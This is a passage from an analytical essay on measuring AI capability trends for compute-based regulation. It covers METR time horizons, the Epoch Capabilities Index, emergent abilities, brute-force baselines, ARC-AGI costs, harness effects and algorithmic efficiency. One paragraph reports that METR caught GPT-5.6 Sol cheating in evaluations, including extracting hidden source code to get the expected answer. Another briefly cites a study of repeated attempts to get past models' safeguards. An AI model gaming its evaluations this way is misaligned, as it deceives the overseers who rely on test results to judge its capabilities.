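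The shape of the trend also depends on the unit. Lewis found that each time the horizon doubles, models complete about six percentage points more of METR's tasks. A doubling every four months therefore adds 18 points a year, or 28 points per tenfold increase in compute at the same 4.5-fold annual growth. Results that look like a power law when capability is measured in hours become a straight line against log compute when it is measured as the percentage of tasks completed.

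Lewis thinks measuring capability in hours exaggerates the gains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If each minute of horizon represented the same amount of capability, that one update would be a larger advance than all earlier AI research combined. The time people need for a task also seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty. Few people would call METR's own engineers ten times as capable as its hired testers, though the engineers were about ten times as fast on tasks taken from METR's code.

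Hours of human work have a practical meaning that percentages of a task suite lack. Employers pay for those hours, and some attackers can't get enough skilled labour. The time horizon is therefore the better unit for estimating how much human work a model could replace, provided the tasks resemble that work. It is a poor measure of how much more capable one model is than another.

### How far to trust the readings

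METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models of early 2026. Its interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reported, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little to set an upper limit on its ability. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite.

Cheating also complicates measurement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating attempts.

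The human times are uncertain as well. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Growth rates are therefore safer to use than the horizon of any one model. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, the doubling time could change too, but this bias remains untested.

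METR published a new task suite on 20 November 2026 alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which would be tenfold growth a year. The models did much worse on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful.

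Results from real work also suggest shorter task lengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The agents would therefore succeed half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. The comparison is loose, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work.

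The unit becomes unclear for very long tasks. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that most months-long human tasks involve collaboration, while its own tasks are self-contained. METR therefore has no right answer for what a three-year horizon would mean.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a limited range of ability, since weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins about 50 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale. As Lewis describes the method, Epoch AI gives each model a capability θ and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a, and assumes that

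score / (1 − score) = e^(a(θ − d))

A program finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If a is 1, a model that scores 88 percent is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27 percent is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took more than one.

Each additional unit of θ multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. If ECI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the odds of success therefore follow a power law in compute, fitted across many benchmarks. The ratio of two ECI values has no meaning, because Epoch AI chose the zero point and the size of the unit. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and scores 150 on the current one.

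A straight line also doesn't prove that each step adds equal capability. The spacing between models depends on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models. He also doubts the index's apparent acceleration in 2024, because many new benchmarks from that period test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at the same time. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in the WeirdML benchmark. Lewis suspects that the first two checks share the index's bias, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

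ECI and METR's time horizon can give different impressions of the same model. Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the position of Anthropic's Mythos on METR's chart caused alarm in May 2026, although the model was not far off the trend on ECI. This is partly because ECI correlates well with the logarithm of the time horizon, so an ordinary increase in ECI can correspond to a very large increase in hours.

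Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). With compute growing fivefold a year, 14 points a year is 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, if the whole gain is attributed to compute. The measured trend also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises a METR study of Anthropic that estimates progress since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models.

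### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 models' scores on short arithmetic problems stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a trend line will not show them in advance.

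Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp rise often comes from the scoring. An arithmetic test that accepts only exact answers works like the ten-step task, since every digit must be right. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the scores improved smoothly. They also found that over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

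Later work has not fully settled the matter. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models further on a task and used the results to predict when larger ones would begin to succeed at it. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times the compute, which gives useful notice but is less than one tenfold step on the axis.

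Schaeffer's argument convincingly explains many of the jumps, but they can still be dangerous. Someone who gets only nine of the ten steps needed to break into a computer network right doesn't get in. In the invented table, success on the whole task rises from 6 to 52 percent between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and that is the increase a regulator would care about. The score per step rises smoothly and can give an early warning, but only to someone who has measured it and knows roughly how many steps the task needs.

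### Averages and single capabilities

Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks. They find the correlation good enough to allow predictions on existing benchmarks, but compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. An average can rise smoothly even if performance on every task jumps abruptly. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and models go from failing to solving each one at a particular amount of compute. If those amounts are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the average score rises by a steady 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The trend line accurately predicts the average score after the next tenfold increase, but not which ten additional tasks the model will solve.

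An average can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs, 35 percent of attempts to launch them and 25 percent of attempts to write code for running finished models. Dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity have less in common than these tasks, which all belong to the same field. Post-training adds to the problem because, as Erben and colleagues note, it can greatly improve a specific capability with comparatively little compute.

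The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Average scores are fairly good evidence for a general standard like this. A law aimed at models that can help make a biological weapon concerns one specific capability, and a regulator cannot determine from average scores or the compute behind them when a model acquires it. Compute can narrow down which models to test, but the regulator still has to test that capability, including its separate steps, and repeat the test after substantial post-training.

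## How to tell brute-force gains from a better system

A model's score on a capability test depends on how much compute it may use on each task. A developer can raise the score by brute force, letting the same model try many more times, or by building a system that gets more out of each attempt. Either gain can appear as a rising line on a chart with inference compute or cost per task on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Anyone setting a training threshold needs to tell the two apart, because a user with the old model and enough money could have reached the brute-force score without a new training run.

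### The brute-force baseline

Judging whether a new system beats brute force means working out what brute force would have achieved. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Coverage is the share of a test's problems that at least one of k attempts solves, and its expected value is

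coverage(k) = 1 − mean of (1 − p)^k

where the mean runs over all the problems in the test.

On a single problem, the chance of success climbs fast with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance reaches 20 percent after ln(0.8) ÷ ln(1 − p) attempts and 80 percent after ln(0.2) ÷ ln(1 − p). The second number is 7.2 times the first for any p, so the climb from 20 to 80 percent always takes less than a tenfold increase in attempts. The score on a whole test climbs more slowly because its problems differ in difficulty. The mixed test in the table has problems whose p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1.

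| Attempts per problem | One problem with p = 1% | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 98% |

After k attempts at each problem, the model has usually solved those where its chance of success per attempt is well above 1/k and failed those where it is well below. Ten times as many attempts lower that boundary by one order of magnitude. This adds another quarter of the problems, because the test spreads their success rates evenly on a log scale over four orders of magnitude. Coverage therefore rises in a nearly straight line of about 25 points per tenfold increase in attempts, and going from 20 to 80 percent takes over 300 times as many. The slope depends on how widely the test spreads those success rates. If they covered six orders of magnitude, the same model would gain about 17 points per tenfold increase.

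Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this account on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests meant to get past models' safeguards. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Coverage, the average success rate across all of them, improved much more slowly. It roughly followed the power law −ln(coverage) = a × k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b depends on how many problems have a success chance close to zero. The exception was a small Llama model whose safeguards failed on every request within the attempts allowed. Coverage rose faster than any power law for this model because no very hard requests held the average down.

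Because p is unknown, testers estimate coverage from N recorded attempts per problem, of which C are correct. Substituting C/N for p in the formula underestimates coverage on average. With one success in ten attempts, for example, the formula gives a 41 percent chance of success within five attempts. The better method calculates the share of all possible groups of five attempts that include the correct one, which is 50 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a distribution to single-attempt success rates and used it to predict coverage at larger k. In simulated data, this achieved the same accuracy as the usual curve fit with 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute.

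When a developer publishes only a single-attempt score s, readers can still calculate an upper limit on coverage after k attempts. For a given average score, coverage is highest if all problems are equally hard, so the limit is 1 − (1 − s)^k. A model that scores 5 percent in one attempt cannot exceed about 26 percent in six. If a new system scores above this limit with the compute of six old attempts, brute force does not explain the gain. A score below the limit is inconclusive, because real tests mix easy and hard problems, which usually makes coverage much lower than the limit.

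### What repeated attempts achieved in practice

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested brute force on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. The models are long out of date, but the results show how much repetition alone can raise a score. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 percent in one attempt and 56 percent within 250, a gain of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43 percent, so a chart showing only the final scores would have made the older DeepSeek model look like a new generation.

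Even a very small model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27 percent on a mathematics test with one attempt per problem to 57 percent with 10,000. Some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since the test counts only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by a larger Llama model to easier problems and found sound reasoning in over 90 percent, but that is weak evidence about Pythia's reasoning. More attempts help only when each has some chance of succeeding, and no Pythia model solved any of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

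Within a family of models, the curves had similar slopes when attempts were plotted on a log scale, and differed mainly in horizontal position. The larger model needed fewer attempts by a roughly constant factor to reach the same result, so more training appeared as a shift to the left. A buyer could often choose between paying for a better model and paying for more attempts. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o fixed 24 percent for $39.

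These gains are usable only if someone can recognise a correct answer. Programs can run a software fix against tests, but a mathematics problem in ordinary language has no such check. On one set of these problems, a Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9 percent at 100 attempts to 98.4 percent at 10,000. Of three automatic ways of picking a final answer, the one that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. A majority vote, for example, picks the most common answer, so it misses a correct answer that appears only rarely.

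An imperfect check can also inflate the score. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. If each wrong fix has a 1 percent chance of passing such a suite, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of 250 wrong fixes will pass. Removing those problems barely changed the paper's findings, but the risk grows with the number of attempts.

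For dangerous capabilities, coverage is the relevant score when a misuser can check results quickly and with few resources. For example, someone trying to break into a computer network soon finds out whether an attempt worked. When each attempt may take weeks and scarce materials, as with a laboratory protocol, the single-attempt score is closer to the real risk.

### Signs of a better system on a log-x chart

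Brute force typically has exponentially rising costs, but refined methods can too. In the Forethought essay on log-x charts, Ord therefore compares whole curves. This comparison requires overlapping budgets. If the old system cost $1 to $10 per task and the new one $100 to $1,000, the chart has no scores for both systems at the same cost, and the new system's higher score could be due to the extra spending alone.

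Where the budgets overlap, a better system's curve can be further to the left, rise more steeply, or level off at a higher score. In the next table, an invented old system scores 20 percent at $1 per task and gains 20 points per tenfold increase in cost.

| System | Cost of reaching 40% | Cost of reaching 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | $10 | $1,000 |
| Three times cheaper at every score | $3.30 | $333 |
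| Twice the slope | $3.20 | $32 |

The two improved systems look equally good at a score of 40 percent, and only a comparison at a higher score shows that one needs a tenth as much compute as the other. A higher plateau can matter even more, because if the old system levels off at 40 percent, no amount of compute will get it to 80.

A shift to the left is the most common kind of progress. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (July 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a combined index of benchmarks, at about a third of the cost. The comparison uses only one point from each curve, so it can't show whether the saving is uniform or the slope is steeper.

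Ord illustrates a steeper slope with game-playing programs. A basic program examines every sequence of moves up to a fixed depth. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead means examining 30^6, or 729 million, sequences. Alpha-beta pruning skips a line of play once it is clear that the opponent has a reply good enough to rule it out. If the program examines the best moves first, the exponent halves, and looking six moves ahead takes on the order of 30^3, or 27,000, sequences. The compute required still grows exponentially with depth, but each tenfold increase in compute now adds twice as many moves of lookahead.

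Ord points to a chart from METR's RE-Bench (2024) in which human results on machine-learning research tasks rise more steeply with the time allowed than those of language models. The models date from 2024 and cannot represent today's. One likely reason for the difference is that people learn from their failed attempts, whereas the attempts in a brute-force baseline are independent. Brown and colleagues suggested giving models access to their earlier attempts for the same reason.

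### Falling costs and longer tasks

Ord thinks that cutting exponential costs by a constant factor is usually not great progress. That is fair for a single release, but constant factors multiply when they recur every year. Ord uses a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of a given result, from better methods and cheaper chips combined. At that rate, the cost falls tenfold about every 20 months. On a curve that rises 20 points per tenfold increase in spending, the score at a fixed budget would then rise 12 points a year with no change in slope. These repeated shifts may matter more to a forecast than the shape of the curve.

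Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to treating every rise in inference cost as brute force, because a person also costs twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. He proposes dividing a model's cost by what a person would charge for the same task. If an old model did one-hour tasks for $10 and a new one does four-hour tasks for $40, spending per task has quadrupled, but the model's cost per hour of equivalent human work is unchanged. The gain is due to brute force only if the model's cost has also risen as a fraction of the human cost.

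Greenblatt expects the cost of a model's work to grow in proportion to task length up to a point, after which further spending brings much poorer returns. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came at a roughly constant, low fraction of human cost. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show how much progress is of each kind. The proportional range may also be shorter in ordinary work than on well-specified tests, since a model that lacks an employee's knowledge of a project tries more wrong approaches. The correction is still necessary for measures such as METR's time horizon, where the tasks get longer, but it changes little on a fixed set of puzzles that people solve for a few dollars each.

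### o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 ask the solver to infer a rule from examples on coloured grids, which most people find easy. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples per task and 87.5 percent with 1,024. OpenAI's o1 had scored no more than 32 percent, and the public mostly saw the difference as three months of progress.

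We can separate the steps using the published token counts. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens on 100 tasks, and the larger one used 5.7 billion. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run used about 170 times as many samples of the same length. The last 12 points are therefore a brute-force gain, at a little over 5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

The larger jump from o1 to the six-sample o3 is harder to interpret. As Forethought points out, the low-compute version of o3 used more than ten times as much inference compute as the low-compute o1, and the published chart doesn't show both models at the same cost. Joining the points by eye suggests that o3's curve was higher, but Ord called the data weak evidence. He saw a clearer improvement between the preview and final versions of o1, equivalent to a threefold fall in cost.

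ARC Prize argued that o3 was more than brute force. Its predecessors' scores had risen only from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in four years, and ARC Prize thought no amount of extra compute would have taken GPT-4 to o3's score. The argument has some merit, but it compares GPT-4o's ordinary score with the result of a long search. According to Brown and colleagues, Greenblatt had already found that scores on ARC puzzles rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. The right baseline would have been GPT-4o with the same token budget as o3, which ARC Prize's report does not include.

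A developer's token counts are a firmer basis for comparison than dollar figures based on another model's price. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize first estimated the cost of the larger run at around $3,000 per task, then at possibly $30,000. ARC Prize later settled on $4,560, using the price of o3-pro. The token count stayed at 57 million per task, and only the assumed price per token changed.

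### How fast the cost fell

In January 2025, Ord used the o3 result to forecast when AI would beat 88 percent at human cost. He compared the $3,000 estimate with the $3 that an untrained person would charge, a thousandfold gap. If the cost falls fourfold each year, closing that gap takes log(1,000) ÷ log(4), or about five years. Ord added that the efficiency estimates came from training and might not apply to inference, and guessed that AI would reach the goal in less than six years.

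It took less than two years. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives GPT-5's score as 65.7 percent at $0.51 per task. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 75 percent for $0.49. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports 90.5 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro at a cost about 390 times lower than o3-preview's, which implies about $12. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified 98 percent at $0.52 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

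| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | about $12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | by July 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all cost about 50 cents per task, so this comparison passes the overlap test that the comparison of o1 and o3 failed. Because the price did not change, spending more on each task cannot explain the rise from 66 to 98 percent. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per task, so Gemini 3.1 Pro beats o3-preview's best score at about a tenth of the human price.

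Part of the surprise comes from Ord's starting point near the top of o3-preview's curve, which was so flat there that the last 12 points took 170 times the compute. A successor that scored only 12 points higher at every level of compute would reach 87.5 percent at the cheaper setting and cut the cost of that score 170-fold, without being nearly 170 times as efficient elsewhere on the curve. The price of scoring around 75 percent, where o3-preview was much cheaper to run, fell about 50-fold in eleven months, while the price of scoring around 88 percent fell 390-fold in twelve. Even a 50-fold drop is far faster than fourfold a year. Converting a cost gap into years is more reliable when the comparison covers several scores, and least reliable at the score where the old curve is flattest.

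Training aimed at the benchmark probably explains some of the rest. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. The Decoder reported that the released model beat o1 by about 20 percent but scored well below the preview. Using less compute per task may also explain some of that gap.

Results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, suggest how much specialised design can achieve at a fixed cost. *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5* reports that GPT-5 Mini, a general-purpose model, scored 4.4 percent at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in a competition for purpose-built systems scored 24 percent at the same cost, though on a different hidden set of puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that a company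 called Poetiq reached 75 percent by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2, and that an observer objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI.

The general models carried much of their progress over to the harder set, ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 scored under 3 percent and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9 percent. Progress on grid puzzles did not at first extend to ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The fall in cost on ARC-AGI-1 was real, but it applies to one kind of puzzle and shouldn't be used as a general rate of AI progress.

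### The same model in two harnesses

A system can also improve without any change to the model. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task and controls what the model remembers. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with ARC Prize's generic harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, the score rose to 38.3 percent with a sixth of the output tokens.

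OpenAI had a stake in this result, but ARC Prize found the same pattern with a later model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs on a hidden set of games for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

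| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

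The headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are each harness's best result across six settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 at high, and the better harness costs less both times. Brute force cannot produce a higher score at a lower cost. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting with both harnesses, presumably because a model that has understood a game wastes fewer moves. If these runs were charted with cost on a logarithmic x-axis, the trend would slope downward, with the best scores near the left edge.

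ARC Prize also counted the model's actions, which helps detect brute force because it normally takes many of them. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. The low count rules out trying moves in the game at random until something works, but not trial and error inside the model's hidden reasoning.

The Standard result is better for comparing developers, since every model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter result better estimates what users can get from this model. A regulator assessing risk should use the Provider Adapter result, because people misusing the model will pick the harness that works. A chart that takes older models' scores from one harness and a newer model's from the other would make a change in software look like a gain from training compute.

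Selection can create a similar error when many people attack the same problem. If each of 300 independent groups has a 1 percent chance of solving it with AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent. News that "AI has solved" a problem is therefore a coverage result with an unknown number of attempts, k. It shows that the capability exists, but a score from one run at a fixed budget is a much better guide to what the next user should expect.

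### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds to a model's training compute, but it may work partly by making brute force more productive. In October 2025 Ord argued that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use much longer reasoning, which users then pay for on every task. He started from OpenAI's two launch charts for o1, which both plot scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, against compute. The compute axes have no numbers, but Ord read each as covering a hundredfold increase. Over that range, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference compute and from about 33 to 66 percent with more reinforcement learning.

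By this reading, performance on a log scale of compute rises about half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with inference. A gain that takes 100 times the inference compute would therefore take 10,000 (100^2) times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord found supporting evidence in o3, whose reinforcement learning compute he put at ten times o1's. Users of o1 could match o3 with about three times as many tokens, close to the square root of ten. He also estimated that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, roughly one generation of GPT models, gives the same gain as a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

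Developers could scale up reinforcement learning despite such poor returns at first because it started with so little compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds about 9 percent to the total. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large.

Ord's ratios also imply a best split of training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Six tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute (a millionfold) give the same gain as two in pre-training compute (a hundredfold), so each one adds a third as many points. On a log-x line, the marginal gain is proportional to the slope divided by the compute already in use. An extra FLOP therefore adds more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training until reinforcement learning reaches a third of pre-training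 compute, or a quarter of the total. This assumes that the two gains add up. The result is within the 20 to 28 percent that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* estimated for small models by other means, though the agreement could be luck.

One reply to Ord was that developers are also improving training data and tasks, and a curve of scores against compute leaves those improvements out. Another was that pre-training had not stalled, contrary to his premise, since GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on a software benchmark. Ord answered that benchmarks come and go too quickly for a firm comparison and that GPT-4.5 had impressed people far less than GPT-4 did.

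The slopes are rough because they come mainly from one company's charts of one mathematics competition. The ARC-AGI-1 results also count against a strong version of the claim, since scores rose by a third of the scale while the price per task stayed at about 50 cents. Better training must have contributed to that rise, though nobody outside the companies can say how much of it was reinforcement learning. Ord's estimate is a good reason to expect less from the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning than from the last few, but it is too uncertain to use as a conversion rate in a regulation.

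### What to ask a developer for

Forethought recommends that developers plot each system at several inference budgets, alongside a brute-force baseline and human performance. A regulator who receives a log-x chart as evidence can ask for the following.

- The tokens or FLOP per task at every point, with numbers on the axis. Prices can go alongside, but they include discounts and profit margins.
- The previous system's results at the new system's budgets. Three or more budgets per system are enough to see whether the slope or the plateau has changed.
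- The number of attempts and successes on each problem for the previous model, from which anyone can calculate the baseline.
- The rule for choosing a final answer. If the developer kept any correct attempt, the figure is coverage, and the score with a realistic selection method should stand next to it.
- The time and money that people need for the same tasks.
- The harness, tools and effort setting for each score, and whether the developer chose them before or after seeing the results.
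- Any training on the benchmark's own tasks or on imitations of them, and a score on comparable tasks written after the training data was collected.
- The runs missing from the chart. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for instance, states that it shows only systems that took less than $10,000 to run, a rule that would exclude the $456,000 run of o3-preview.

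## How to separate added compute from more efficient methods

In a chart of each year's best models, gains from other improvements look like gains from compute. Over the same period, developers also cleaned their training data, changed the design of their models and found better post-training methods, all of which can raise scores without extra compute. A threshold counts only compute, so anyone setting one needs to know how much of the rise in scores came from compute.

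### One chart, two unknowns

Researchers express better methods in the same unit as compute. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If new methods reach an old result with a third of the compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25. On a log-x chart the score then follows

score = a + b log10(C × A)

where C is training compute and A is efficiency relative to the reference year. If C grows by a factor g each year and A by a factor h, then

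points per year = b × (log10 g + log10 h)

Frontier models' scores give the points per year, and estimates of their training compute give g. One equation can't determine the two unknowns, the slope b and the efficiency gain h. The table applies this to the Epoch Capabilities Index at 14 points a year, with compute growing fivefold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Share of progress due to compute | Points a year if compute stopped growing |
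|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 3-fold | 11.9 | 59% | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 9.5 | 47% | 7.4 |
| 16-fold | 7.4 | 37% | 8.9 |

All four rows fit the same chart equally well. To choose between them, researchers need models that differ in compute or in methods, but not both.

### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

One approach is to fix a score and track the least training compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

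*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, applied the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. It used Artificial Analysis' index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, MIRI picked the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and 57-fold in an average that gave more weight to levels with better data, which the title rounds to 60.

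The twelve lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and each is based on two to eight models. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same capability level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. The field's methods didn't improve tenfold in a week, so Grok 3 was probably an inefficient model. Still, leaving out both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B only lowers the weighted average to 44-fold a year and doesn't change the median. Errors in the compute estimates are harder to rule out, because the method picks the lowest estimate at each level. An early version gave 200-fold a year, largely because a couple of those estimates were wrong.

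The share of progress credited to better methods also depends on the target score, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains. Better methods look unimportant if the target is easy, because the old methods soon reach it as compute grows. If the target is hard, the old methods might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

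MIRI also distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier. Catch-up is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. It can be quick because later developers know the capability is achievable and can train on the leading model's outputs. Progress at the frontier is the gain in the best models' capabilities that comes from better methods. Measuring it requires knowing what the old methods would have achieved with today's compute, and usually nobody has run that experiment.

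MIRI's overall forecast for catch-up was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. A commenter who called the method unreliable forecast a 13-fold fall on the same measure over the following year, but warned that the measure overstates real catch-up.

### Regressions across hundreds of models

A regression uses the whole set of models and estimates the effects of compute and time together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from Hoffmann's formula for the loss and replaces the number of parameters N with an effective number that grows every year:

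effective N = N × e^(r(Y − Y0))

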